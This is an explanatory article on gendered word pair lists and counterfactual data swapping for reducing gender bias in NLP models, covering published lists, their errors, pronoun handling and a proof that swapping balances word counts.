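# Gendered word pairs and counterfactual data swapping in language models

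## What gendered word pairs are and why text is swapped

A gendered word pair is two words that people treat as male and female counterparts, such as "man" and "woman" or "actor" and "actress". A collection of such pairs is a pair list, and a swap replaces every listed word in a text with its counterpart. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "the woman cleaned the kitchen", which becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen". Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, swap whole collections of text. They train models on the swapped text to weaken gender stereotypes and test models on it to detect them.

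### Why a model links engineers with men

A program that learns from text picks up whatever regularities help it predict that text, including many that involve gender. "He is an engineer" appears more often than "she is an engineer" because more engineers are men, as Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*. A system trained on such text will probably link the job with men, even if no one programs it to. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) found that their models' gender bias grew as training went on and errors fell.

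Training text can be heavily skewed toward men. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that over 80% of the entities mentioned with a gendered pronoun in OntoNotes 5.0, a standard collection of annotated text, were male. Mentions of men were also more than twice as likely to contain a job title as mentions of women. A model trained on OntoNotes therefore has few examples of women to learn from, and even fewer that include their jobs.

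Adding a swapped copy of the text evens out how often "he" and "she" appear with a given job. Suppose a collection has 90 sentences that pair "he" with "engineer" and 10 that pair "she" with it. The swapped copy has 10 and 90, so a model that trains on both gets 100 of each, and the pronoun no longer helps it predict the job. Patterns that don't depend on gender, such as engineers designing bridges, remain in both copies. Lu and colleagues named this method of training on the original and swapped text together counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). Any human labels carry over unchanged, so if annotators marked "the doctor" and "he" as the same person, "the doctor" and "she" are marked as the same person in the copy.

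The balanced text less accurately reflects who works as an engineer, and some researchers think that matters. *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post by Arvind Narayanan on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, objected to debiasing in general. With two colleagues, Narayanan had found that word statistics alone could predict the percentage of US workers who were women in each of 50 occupations. Narayanan considered such associations part of what words mean, so that removing them damages meaning, and preferred to change how a system acts on what it has learned. Hal Daumé III, another computer scientist, replied in the comments that "doctor" may correlate with "male" without maleness being any part of its meaning. Swapping makes sense only if Daumé is at least roughly right, because it requires a distinction between words that are male or female by definition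 and words that are only associated with men or women.

### Gender in words, in grammar and in people

In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé (2019) used distinctions from linguistics to break up the loose category of "gendered words".

Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs." The word doesn't have to refer to a particular person. In "Every son loves his parents", "son" takes "his" even though no specific son is meant. Grammatical gender is a noun class that other words in the sentence must agree with. In Spanish, changing *el ingeniero experto* (the male expert engineer) to the female *la ingeniera experta* means changing all three words, because the article and adjective must agree with the noun. Linguists generally hold that English has no grammatical gender, which is a large part of why replacing single words nearly works in English.

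A referent's gender is the gender of the person a speaker has in mind, as far as the wording marks it. "She" marks it when said of a particular colleague. "Policeman" marks it when it refers to a particular man, but not in a remark about what every policeman ought to do. The wording can also vary for the same person. Cao and Daumé, for example, mention men who perform drag and go by "she" on stage and "he" off it. An occupational stereotype is an expectation that readers bring to the text. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" picture a woman, though neither "cousin" nor "librarian" is female by definition.

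Pair lists include pronouns and words with lexical gender but omit words like "librarian", "nurse" and "engineer". The method depends on omitting them, because if nurse/doctor were on the list, the swap would turn "she is a nurse" into "he is a doctor", and the copy would repeat the stereotype it was supposed to offset.

Some words are hard to classify as gendered by definition. "Actress" is female by definition, but Cao and Daumé note that "actor" is male by definition only in some varieties of English and elsewhere merely suggests a man. A list of pairs also has only a male and a female column, which leaves out people who use singular "they". Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) reviewed 304 papers in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* and found that most had the same limit, treating gender as binary.

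### What the models do with words

Researchers have tried swapping on several kinds of system. One is the word embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from the words that appear near that word in text, so words with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied an embedding learned from Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each word. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king" or "homemaker" from "computer programmer", hence the paper's title.

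These associations depend on more than how often words appear next to each other. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers don't specify the gender readers expect. Someone who only counted these phrases would conclude that nursing is a male job, but "nurse" still lies closer to "female" in the embedding.

*N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), defines a language model as one that assigns a probability to each possible next word. Developers still train large language models to predict words. Stereotypes appear as uneven probabilities. In one example from Lu and colleagues, "doctor" was about 5% more probable after "He is a" than after "She is a", while "nurse" was about 2% more probable after "She is a". These gaps are small, but a model makes a great many predictions.

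Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text that it has not seen. To compute it, one takes the probability that the model gives to the whole text, inverts it, and adjusts for length by taking the *N*th root, where *N* is the number of words:

$$\text{perplexity}(w_1 \dots w_N) = P(w_1 \dots w_N)^{-1/N}$$

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a language of three words, "red", "green" and "blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text, because three words are equally likely at every step. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue". A lower perplexity is better, and researchers who train on swapped text use it to check that the model still predicts ordinary language well. Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies.

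Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "Victoria Chen, CFO of Megabucks Banking, saw her pay jump", where a system should connect "her" with Chen. Many systems score each possible link and use the scores to group the words. These scores can reflect stereotypes. In "The doctor ran because she is late", a system may give the link between "doctor" and "she" a lower score than it would give "doctor" and "he" if only the pronoun were changed.

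A bias score measures such gaps. Lu and colleagues subtract the model's score for the swapped version of a sentence from its score for the original, then average the results over a set of sentences about one occupation. Zero means that on average the pronoun made no difference. For a total over many occupations, they average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring direction. Otherwise a lean towards men for "doctor" could cancel a lean towards women for "nurse", and a thoroughly stereotyped model could score zero.

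The best-known bias score for embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) used it to compare how close two sets of words, such as career words and family words, are to two others, such as male and female names. Such scores measure direct bias, the association of a neutral word with gendered words. Bolukbasi and colleagues also described indirect bias, the association between neutral words that share a gender stereotype. In their embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they calculated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". Indirect bias is harder to remove because it can persist even without "he" and "she" in the vocabulary.

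### From vectors to training text

Researchers in this area first used gendered word pairs to locate gender in an embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues usually get the credit for their 2016 paper, but Schmidt (2015) had already published the basic idea that October in a blog post, *Rejecting the gender binary*. Schmidt trained an embedding on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers and subtracted "he" from "she" to get a direction that runs from male words to female ones. Removing that direction, and the one between "man" and "woman", from every word moved "guy" from the 1,826th closest word to "she" to about the sixth.

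Schmidt then had the program search for counterparts by matching words that became each other's nearest partner once gender was removed. It found 377 pairs. Uncle/aunt, actor/actress, priest/nun, genius/goddess and surgeon/nurse were all near the top of the list. Uncle/aunt and actor/actress are the kind of pair such a list should contain, but genius/goddess and surgeon/nurse are stereotypes. The two kinds can't be cleanly separated using an embedding alone, so someone has to decide which pairs to include.

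Bolukbasi and colleagues independently developed a more robust method and described Schmidt's as similar but simpler. Single pairs are unreliable because words have several senses ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation), so they combined ten pairs, including she/he and mother/father, into one gender direction. They then removed that direction from neutral words such as "receptionist" but kept it in words such as "queen". This method, called projection debiasing, uses linear algebra to change the word vectors and leaves the text unchanged.

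In 2018, two groups swapped gendered words in training text instead of only changing word vectors. Zhao and colleagues swapped the OntoNotes training data for coreference systems, using rules derived from rewrites by crowd workers. Lu and colleagues swapped training text for both coreference systems and language models, and called the method of Zhao's group "independently discovered". Text swapping was still closely connected to the work on embeddings. Kai-Wei Chang co-wrote both the 2016 embedding paper and the paper by Zhao's group, and both 2018 groups tried combining swapping with projection debiasing. Lu and colleagues had a practical reason to go beyond vectors, since considerable bias remained in the systems they built on debiased embeddings.

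### Three uses of a pair list

Researchers now use pair lists to change training text, change test text and measure embeddings. These uses have different requirements, so a list that works well for one can work poorly for another.

For training text, the word list's coverage matters most. A gendered word missing from the list keeps its old associations in both the original and the swapped copy, which doubles the evidence for them. An occasional clumsy sentence probably does less harm, since the model trains on so many others.

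Clumsy sentences are a bigger problem in test text, where researchers compare a trained model's performance on the original and swapped versions. If the swap produces nonsense, the model may fail for that reason, and the failure will look like bias. When Zhao and colleagues ran their systems on swapped OntoNotes text, they warned that the swapping program could have caused some of the mistakes.

Measuring embeddings does not involve changing any text. The researcher checks which word of a pair another word lies closer to. A pair used this way is called a base pair. A few base pairs can be enough if the words are common and have few other meanings. For these reasons, Bolukbasi and colleagues chose "she" and "he" for their occupation ratings instead of "woman" and "man", because "man" can also mean mankind.

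An experiment that uses the same list of word pairs to produce training text and to measure bias can miss bias that remains in the model. Lu and colleagues used the plain word-for-word swap both to define their bias score and, in its simplest form, to produce training text. They noted that one would then expect the training to neutralise the measured bias completely. A model that has seen "he" and "she" equally often with every occupation should do well on a test that exchanges the two words. It may still associate nursing with women's first names, for example, and only a test with words from outside the list can show whether it does.

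## What the published word lists contain and how they were made

Researchers have picked gendered words by hand, searched dictionary definitions for them and asked crowdworkers to supply them. Later projects most visibly reuse lists from 2016 and 2018, and have copied some of the mistakes in them.

### The lists behind projection debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues used three lists in their work on embeddings. The shortest contains the ten pairs that define the gender direction. Three are pronouns (she/he, herself/himself and her/his), two are family words (mother/father and daughter/son) and one is a pair of first names, Mary/John. The other four are female/male, woman/man, girl/boy and gal/guy. To check these pairs, they asked crowdworkers for words that are male or female by definition and kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender. They then tested whether each suggested word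 lay closer to the half of the pair that matched its gender. This was true of 75% of the words for Mary/John and between 84% and 93% for the other nine pairs.

The second list has 218 single words, such as "queen", whose gender the debiasing should leave alone. The researchers started from 26,377 common words and phrases in the Google News embedding and picked out those whose definition in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, contained one of 14 terms such as "female", "husband" or "son". This also caught words like "mating", which WordNet defines as "the act of pairing a male and female for reproductive purposes". So they went through the results by hand and removed doubtful cases, including "vest", since anyone can wear one.

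Even after that, the list includes "beard", "viagra", "dowry", "deer" and "barbershop". Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that some women have beards and that their choice of words was partly subjective. This hardly matters for their purpose, since the debiasing skips these words.

They then trained a classifier on the 218 words and ran it on the rest of the embedding's 3 million entries, which gave 6,449 gendered words. The files that Bolukbasi and colleagues released with their code include a shorter extended list of 1,441 words. The classifier's F-score, which drops for both missed words and false alarms, was about 0.63 out of 1, so the extended list probably has many errors.

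The third list consists of crowdsourced female-male pairs. The debiasing program makes both words in each pair equally distant from every neutral word, so that "babysit", for example, is as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother".

Crowdworkers sometimes accept loose counterparts. In a related test, ten of them judged pairs that the embedding had produced as analogies to she/he. All ten thought nun/priest and ovarian cancer/prostate cancer made sense, and eight accepted handbag/briefcase. Even if these pairs are fair analogies, a program that swaps "briefcase" for "handbag" adds a stereotype to the text.

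### Picking pairs by hand or from people's rewrites

Lu and colleagues made their list of 124 pairs specifically for swapping text, and they describe the pairs only as "hand-picked". Most are words for family members (nephew/niece), titles (duke/duchess) and jobs (postman/postwoman), with a few for animals (boars/sows). Each word in the printed list belongs to just one pair, so a program looking up a word will find only one partner.

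The list has gaps, though. It includes tutors/governesses but not the singular "tutor", and he/she is the only pronoun pair printed, although according to the paper the program also handles "her", "him" and "his". "Spokesman" is missing altogether, and since it is the tenth most frequent of Bolukbasi and colleagues' 218 words, this omission alone would leave many references to men unswapped in news text.

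Zhao and colleagues got the word pairs for their coreference paper by having crowdworkers edit real phrases. They first replaced names with codes such as "E1" so that names wouldn't reveal gender. They then took every distinct phrase that referred to someone or something in the OntoNotes development set and showed each one to five crowdworkers. The workers marked each phrase as male, female or neither, and rewrote the male and female ones to refer to the other gender.

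A program compared each original with its rewrites and recorded which words had changed. If a worker turned "his mother" into "her father", the program would record the rules "his" → "her" and "mother" → "father". Where workers disagreed, it applied the most frequent edit everywhere. If three people changed "chairman" to "chairwoman" and two chose "chairlady", it would always use "chairwoman". The only exception was "her", which can correspond to "him" or "his". The program kept both rules and chose between them by part of speech.

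This method's advantage is that nobody has to think of the gendered words in advance. But it can only learn from phrases that the workers saw. If "abbess" appears in the training text but not in the development set, the method produces no rule for it. The rules also run in one direction, so there may be a rule that turns one word into another but none that turns it back.

### The 222-pair list

A longer list comes from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a second paper by an overlapping group. The group trained an embedding that stores gender in one of its numbers, so that users can drop that number. To do this, they sorted the vocabulary into male, female and neutral words using WordNet definitions. They also needed pairs, because they estimated the gender direction by averaging the differences between male words and their female counterparts. They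 published their seed words with the code.

A year later, Dinan, Fan and colleagues at Facebook (2019) used the list in *Queens are Powerful too* to swap gendered words in dialogue and to count them. They found that 73% of the gendered words in LIGHT, a collection of conversations set in a fantasy game, were male, compared with 50% in another dialogue collection. They also warned that such lists are incomplete.

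In 2020 the same team released md_gender_bias, a larger collection of data on gender in text. The version on the data-sharing site Hugging Face includes 222 word pairs, which are almost certainly the Zhao list. Its page there, *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, describes the pairs as "common nouns with a masculine and feminine variant", but they also include pronouns, adjectives (fraternal/sororal) and a verb (fathered/mothered).

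Some of the pairs are strange. Hugging Face's copy lists "cialis", another drug for erectile dysfunction, as the male counterpart of "viagra". It also pairs "dowry" with "brideprice", "obstetrics" with "andrology", "womb" with "prostatic_utricle" (a small pouch in the prostate), and "beard" with "toque" (a hat).

Most likely, someone took Bolukbasi and colleagues' 218 words and tried to find a partner for each. "Beard", "viagra", "dowry", "obstetrics" and "womb" are among the 218. Bolukbasi and colleagues had mentioned "beard" as a word that cannot be paired. Their debiased embedding also produced viagra/cialis as an analogy to she/he, and only one of the ten crowdworkers who rated the analogy thought it made sense.

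The list also misspells "goddesses" as "godesses", "baronesses" as "barnoesses" and, presumably, "gentleman" as "mentleman". A program using these pairs would turn "barons" into the non-word "barnoesses", and it would leave a correctly spelled "baronesses" unchanged because the list has no entry for it.

### Loading the list as a dictionary

The worst problem is that many words appear in more than one pair, but the simplest way to program a swap is with a dictionary that stores only one partner per word. In Python and many other languages, a second entry for the same word silently replaces the first.

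Pairs are lost when a user turns them into a dictionary, not in Hugging Face's own code. The loading script in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias classification* (2020) reads one file of male words and one of female words, joins them line by line, and passes on every pair. (One missing line in either file would mismatch all the pairs after it.) In the first 200 of the 222 rows, eight male words and ten female words appear more than once. The table shows some of them, with the partner the dictionary keeps if a program loads those 200 rows in order.

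| Word in the text | Partners, in file order | Partner that survives |
|---|---|---|
| his | her, hers | hers |
| priest | nun, priestess | priestess |
| sir | madam, ma'am, miss | miss |
| bachelor | spinster, maiden, bachelorette | bachelorette |
| her | his, him | him |
| wife | husband, hubby | hubby |
| hostess | host, male_host | male_host |
| lady | lord, fella, mentleman, gentleman | gentleman |

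With this dictionary, "The priest trimmed his beard" becomes "The priestess trimmed hers toque". In the other direction, "The hostess greeted her guests" becomes "The male_host greeted him guests". Swapping twice doesn't always restore the original word, since "husband" becomes "wife" and then "hubby".

"Toque" and "male_host" are rare enough to ignore in a large collection of text, but "his" and "her" are among the most common gendered words in English, and this dictionary swaps both incorrectly whenever they come before a noun. A program that kept the first partner instead would correctly produce "The nun trimmed her toque", but it would also turn "I saw her" into "I saw his". No single entry for "her" is always right, which is why the coreference paper by Zhao and colleagues used part of speech to decide. For words like "priest", the outcome depends only on the order of lines in a file,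 which looks arbitrary.

Anyone using the list can find these collisions in a few minutes by counting repeated words before building the dictionary. Reading a few dozen swapped sentences would also be worthwhile.

### How lists pass from project to project

Software makes word lists easier to reuse. WEFE, a library for measuring bias in embeddings, has a function that downloads Bolukbasi and colleagues' word sets. The Hugging Face project DS-20202/DoubleHardDebias keeps those sets in the same folder as male_word_file.txt and female_word_file.txt, and the md_gender_bias loading script uses the same two file names.

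Papers that reuse a word list do not always credit its original source. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), a paper on reducing bias in text classifiers, attributes its list to a 2021 paper by Kaneko and Bollegala. But the list's female words are in the same order as the md_gender_bias rows, with gaps where the paper dropped words that its language model splits into several pieces. That filter happened to remove the misspellings "godesses" and "barnoesses", but it left "dowry", "convent", "estrogen" and "feminism" as female terms.

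*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) includes a list that also seems to come from the 222 pairs. Someone has evidently cleaned it, since the female side now contains only words for people. It still has the unusual "suitress" on the female side and "divo" and "ballet_dancer" on the male side. "Lady" appears four times, as it does in the first 200 rows of md_gender_bias. According to a note under the list, the repeated words have different partners.

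Later papers sometimes reuse an earlier paper's method. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) trained models on swapped text as Lu and colleagues had, and called their own version "naive". Piotr Mardziel and Anupam Datta worked on both papers.

A new list isn't necessarily better. *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) has a separate list for each collection of text, limited to pairs that occur in it, which sensibly avoids padding the list with words like "toque". But its 15 pairs for the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, have "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones. The list for WikiText-2, which comes from Wikipedia, repeats the mistake for the lower-case words but places "Husband" and "Wife" correctly. The mistake is harmless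 in a swap, because the two words still replace each other, but in a calculation that subtracts female words from male ones, the pair would shift the result in the wrong direction.

The Facebook team distributed a word list but had a more basic objection to such lists. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) pointed out that English word lists cover only explicitly male or female words, while many other words are far more common in writing about one gender. In Wikipedia biographies, for example, "cooking" and "blonde" were among the words most over-represented for women. This is a good reason not to rely on a list to detect all the gender in a text, but it is less of a problem for swapping, which deliberately leaves stereotyped words in place.

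### Inferring gender from dictionary definitions

Lists made by hand also go out of date, and they leave out any word their makers didn't think of. Bartl and Leavy (2022), in *Inferring Gender*, tried to replace such lists with a program that works out a word's lexical gender from its definitions. Bolukbasi and colleagues did something similar with WordNet, but they added a final check by hand.

The program looks up a noun in WordNet, Merriam-Webster and Dictionary.com. In each dictionary, it reads up to 20 words of each of the first four definitions and counts the words from five pairs: woman/man, female/male, wife/husband, daughter/son and mother/father. It labels the noun feminine if there are more female words, masculine if there are more male words, and neutral if there is a tie. For example, Merriam-Webster defines a nun as "a woman belonging to a religious order", so that definition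 counts towards feminine. The program then takes a vote across the three labels. Separate rules handle endings such as "-man" and "-woman", because WordNet, for instance, defines a businessman as "a person".

Bartl and Leavy tested the program on 134 nouns whose gender they considered nearly unambiguous (53 masculine, 53 feminine and 28 neutral). They left out actor/actress because people now use "actor" for women too. The program labelled 87% of the nouns correctly. On 515 nouns from 1,000 random Wikipedia articles, its accuracy was 84%. The vote was much more accurate on these nouns than WordNet alone (63%) or Dictionary.com alone (61%), but only slightly more accurate than Merriam-Webster alone (82%).

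Both figures probably overstate how well the method works. Bartl and Leavy chose the settings, such as the number of definitions, by testing them on the same 134 nouns. The Wikipedia sample contained only nouns that at least one dictionary had already marked as gendered, so a gendered word that all three dictionaries missed could not lower the program's score.

Some errors came from the wording of dictionary definitions. "Widow" was misclassified because WordNet defines it as "a woman whose husband is dead", and the two gendered words cancel out. "Pope" came out neutral, probably because dictionary writers assume readers know popes are men. "Crew" came out masculine because one WordNet definition includes "the team of men manning a racing shell".

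The program also labelled "nurse" as feminine, which is a more serious mistake for anyone who wants to swap text. Some dictionary definitions contain the stereotypes that a pair list is supposed to leave out, so a person still needs to check the output. Checking a few hundred candidates is still much less work than searching the 12,643 nouns in the Wikipedia articles.

The program also labels words one at a time and doesn't pair them. It can label "nun" as female, but someone still has to decide whether the male counterpart should be "monk", "friar" or "priest".

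## How a swap is carried out and what it does to word counts

After researchers choose the pairs, a program applies them, often to millions of sentences. Looking up a word and replacing it is easy. Pronouns cause most of the difficulty, because "her" can become "him" or "his", and "his" can become "her" or "hers". Researchers must also decide whether to add the swapped text to the original or replace the original with it.

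### A formal definition

Lu and colleagues treat a swap as an intervention, a term from causal testing, where a researcher changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and watches the outcome. The intervention *c* is a function that takes a text *x* and returns the swapped text *c*(*x*). The two texts form a matched pair. If each training example consists of a text *x* and its correct label *y*, CDA turns the dataset *D* into

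$$D_{\text{CDA}} = D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x, y) \in D\}$$

Every example stays in the data, and its swapped version is added with the same label. In coreference resolution, that label records which words refer to the same person.

The formula keeps *y* unchanged, on the assumption that the correct label stays the same after the swap. Lu and colleagues state this assumption for coreference, provided that the program generates the swapped sentences properly. Language modelling needs no separate label because the model only has to predict the next word in its training text.

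The right answer can depend on a person's gender, as it obviously does in some medical cases. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models rank emergency patients by urgency, made no swapped versions of 22 cases that involved pregnancy or complaints such as testicular or ovarian problems. Gender can also matter in more ordinary requests. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in someone's gender or race. A language model judged that the difference should affect the answer in 379 pairs, about 15%, such as a request for notable female or male filmmakers. That figure combines gender with race and depends on one model's judgement, so it is only a rough guide to how often swapping gender should change the answer.

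Some labels are text and need swapping too. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) uses pairs made up of a faulty sentence and its correction. If a program swaps the two separately, it may change a word in one and miss it in the other. A model trained on such mismatched pairs could learn to change a person's gender when correcting grammar.

### From word list to swapped sentence

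A typical program goes through five steps:

1. Split the text into tokens, meaning words, spaces and punctuation marks.
2. Tag each word with its part of speech.
3. Look up each word in the pair list, ignoring capitals.
4. Replace each listed word with its partner, using the tag to choose if there are two.
5. Restore the capitals, and change "a" to "an" or back where the new word requires it.

In *Matriarchy Classics*, Draelos (2026) swapped the gendered words throughout *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Great Gatsby*, and describes the errors that each step of the swap prevents. A program that replaces "man" wherever the letters occur turns "manor" into "womanor". A program that applies its rules in sequence may turn "man" into "woman" and then back into "man", so Draelos lets each word change only once. Demir and colleagues replace all the words in a single pass, so that "men and women" becomes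 "women and men".

Ordinary tokenisers can also lose spaces, which makes the text hard to put back together. Draelos wrote a tokeniser that keeps every space and punctuation mark as a token, so joining the tokens restores the layout exactly.

Draelos first listed only singular nouns for the lookup and had the program add an "s" to form plurals, which produced "mans". The final version lists every plural and possessive separately and has over 930 mappings. The program changes "Miss" and "Count" only when they are capitalised, because otherwise "I miss you" would become "I mister you". Even so, a sentence beginning "Count the apples" would become "Countess the apples".

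Lu and colleagues' swap never requires changing "a" to "an" or the reverse, because both words in each of their 124 pairs take the same article, even in uncle/aunt and heir/heiress. They mention adjusting "a" only when they put occupations into test sentences, as in "He is an engineer". Longer lists can include pairs that take different articles. Draelos replaced "tenor" with "alto" by hand in *Gatsby*, and a program making that change would have to turn "a tenor" into "an alto".

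Swapping "he" and "she" doesn't require changing the verb, because both pronouns take the same verb forms. Replacing either one with singular "they" can, so the program in *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* has to find the verb that belongs to each pronoun and change "she runs" to "they run".

Some programs swap tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, instead of whole words. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) did this for GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They were training a small model to imitate a larger one on both versions of a text, so they had to know which position in the swapped version matched which position in the original. GPT-2 has separate tokens for variants of a word, such as "He" and "he" after a space, so their dictionary needed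 an entry for each variant.

Gupta and colleagues read 500 of their swapped sentences and found errors in 22 (4.4%), mostly wrong pronouns, such as "she" for someone with a man's name. Draelos read all of the swapped *Gatsby* and edited about 38 of its 3,407 sentences (1.1%), some for subtle cultural reasons rather than because the program had failed. But Draelos also wrote a list of name replacements for each novel and estimates the human work at about ten hours a book, which is too much to repeat across a training collection of a billion words.

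### The naive and the grammatical swap

Lu and colleagues define two versions of the swap. The naive swap replaces every occurrence of a listed word. To keep sentences sound, the grammatical swap leaves words unchanged if they refer to someone named in the text, so that "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't become "King Elizabeth", and uses part-of-speech tags to choose a partner for "her".

Hall Maudslay and colleagues illustrate the choice between "his" and "him" with "her teacher was proud of her". A dictionary that stores only one partner for "her" can produce the incorrect "his teacher was proud of his" or "him teacher was proud of him". A tagger labels the first "her" as a possessive determiner, a word that marks whose teacher it is, and the second as a personal pronoun. The program then looks up each "her" with its tag, gets "his" for the determiner and "him" for the pronoun, and produces "his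 teacher was proud of him".

The full set of forms shows why this happens.

| Use | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("… left early") | he | she |
| Object ("I saw …") | him | her |
| Before a noun ("… coat is blue") | his | her |
| Standing alone ("that coat is …") | his | hers |
| Reflexive | himself | herself |

"Her" can correspond to either "him" or "his", and "his" can correspond to either "her" or "hers". A program that swaps female words for male ones therefore has to determine how each "her" is used, and one that swaps male words for female ones has to do the same for "his". Most collections of text contain both words, so a program usually has to do both.

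In explaining this, Lu and colleagues write, apparently by mistake, that both "he" and "him" become "her", which would turn "he left early" into "her left early". They almost certainly meant "his" and "him", since their dictionary pairs "he" with "she", and "her" with both "him" and "his". Anyone implementing the method should follow the dictionary instead.

Even with the slip corrected, their rule doesn't cover "hers". Neither does the method of Zhao and colleagues, who used part of speech for "her" but otherwise kept only the most frequent edit for each word. If their crowdworkers mostly changed "his" to "her", "the book is his" would become "the book is her". *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) uses a tagger for "her" and treats cases that need "hers" as rare enough to ignore. That seems fair for training text, where it produces a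 few odd sentences. *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021), a program that makes text gender-neutral, has to handle the same choice, because "his" may become "their" or "theirs". It uses a tagger and a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on each other.

Recent swaps handle pronouns in several other ways. Demir and colleagues look only at the neighbouring words and don't tag anything. Their program replaces "her" with "him" if a verb like "gave" comes just before it or a word like "tomorrow" comes just after it, and with "his" otherwise. They accept some wrong choices because the swap has to run on every response their model produces during training, and calling a second language model each time would be slow.

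Applying the swap twice restores the original text. This property is useful and easy to test, but it doesn't prove that the swapped text is correct. A program that always exchanged "her" and "his" would turn "I saw her" into "I saw his" and then back into "I saw her". It would pass the test on that sentence, even though the swapped version should be "I saw him".

Draelos uses a language model only to choose between two possible replacements for an ambiguous pronoun. Rules first replace "her" with the marker "him/his", and "his" with "her/hers". The model then lists its choice for each marker, and rules insert those choices. A final check tests whether each choice is one of the two allowed. It flagged no errors in *Pride and Prejudice* and four in *The Great Gatsby*.

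However, the check can't catch an answer that is allowed but wrong. For example, "Daisy put her arm through his" became "David put his arm through her". Draelos noticed the mistake only when reading the book, and changed the ending to "through hers".

Asking a language model to do the whole swap would be simpler. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical advice from language models, did this with a prompt that told the model to exchange "he/his/him" and "she/her" and leave the medical content unchanged. Draelos warns against this for novels. Given the opening of *Gatsby* and a similar instruction in July 2026, ChatGPT changed the sex of a dog but not that of a Finnish woman who cooks breakfast. Although this was a single trial, it illustrates the risk that a model will skip swaps that would produce improbable sentences, which are the sentences the method exists to produce.

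### Why the counts come out equal

If 80 sentences in a collection contain "he" and "engineer", and 20 contain "she" and "engineer", CDA gives a model 100 of each.

The result doesn't depend on these numbers or on the word "engineer". Let *s* be the pair list written as a function, so that *s*(he) = she and *s*(she) = he, with *s*(*w*) = *w* for any word *w* not on the list. Assume that *s* is its own inverse, so swapping a word twice gives the same word back. Let *n*(*g*, *w*) be the number of original sentences containing both the listed word *g* and the unlisted word *w*.

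A swapped sentence contains *g* and *w* exactly when its original contained *s*(*g*) and *w*. The swapped copy therefore has *n*(*s*(*g*), *w*) such sentences, and the two copies together have

$$n_{\text{CDA}}(g, w) = n(g, w) + n(s(g), w)$$

To get the count for the partner word, put *s*(*g*) in place of *g*:

$$n_{\text{CDA}}(s(g), w) = n(s(g), w) + n(s(s(g)), w) = n(s(g), w) + n(g, w)$$

The last step uses *s*(*s*(*g*)) = *g*, which means that swapping a word twice returns the original word. The two totals are equal, so every unlisted word appears as often with one word of a pair as with the other.

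The balance extends to whole phrases. Swapping the augmented collection again would turn the original into the copy and the copy into the original, leaving the collection as a whole unchanged. "He is a brilliant engineer" must therefore occur exactly as often as "she is a brilliant engineer", and "he phoned his wife" as often as "she phoned her husband". A model that only counted phrases would give both versions the same probability.

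The proof holds only if *w* is not on the list of swapped pairs. It doesn't apply to "king", for example, which becomes "queen" in the copy. This exception is desirable because "he" should appear with "king" more often than "she" does.

Balanced counts also require a list that is its own inverse, and some lists deliberately aren't. Draelos changes "mayoress" to "mayor" but leaves "mayor" unchanged, because modern readers would find "mayoress" odd. That works in a novel, but in training text it leaves the counts unbalanced. If 80 sentences about a budget had "mayor" and 20 had "mayoress", the copy would have "mayor" in all 100, so the original and copy together would have 180 uses of "mayor" and 20 of "mayoress". The balance also fails when the program mistags a word or leaves it unswapped because it refers to a named person.

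The proof also fails for pronouns, even if the tagger never errs. The program treats the two uses of "her" as different words, but they are spelled the same in the text a model is trained on. Suppose that after augmentation a collection has, for each gender, 30 object pronouns, 60 possessives before a noun and 10 standing alone. It contains "him" 30 times and "his" 70 times, but "her" 90 times and "hers" 10 times. The male and female totals are both 100, but no male form appears as often as "her". Of the pronouns, only he/she and himself/herself end up with exactly equal word counts.

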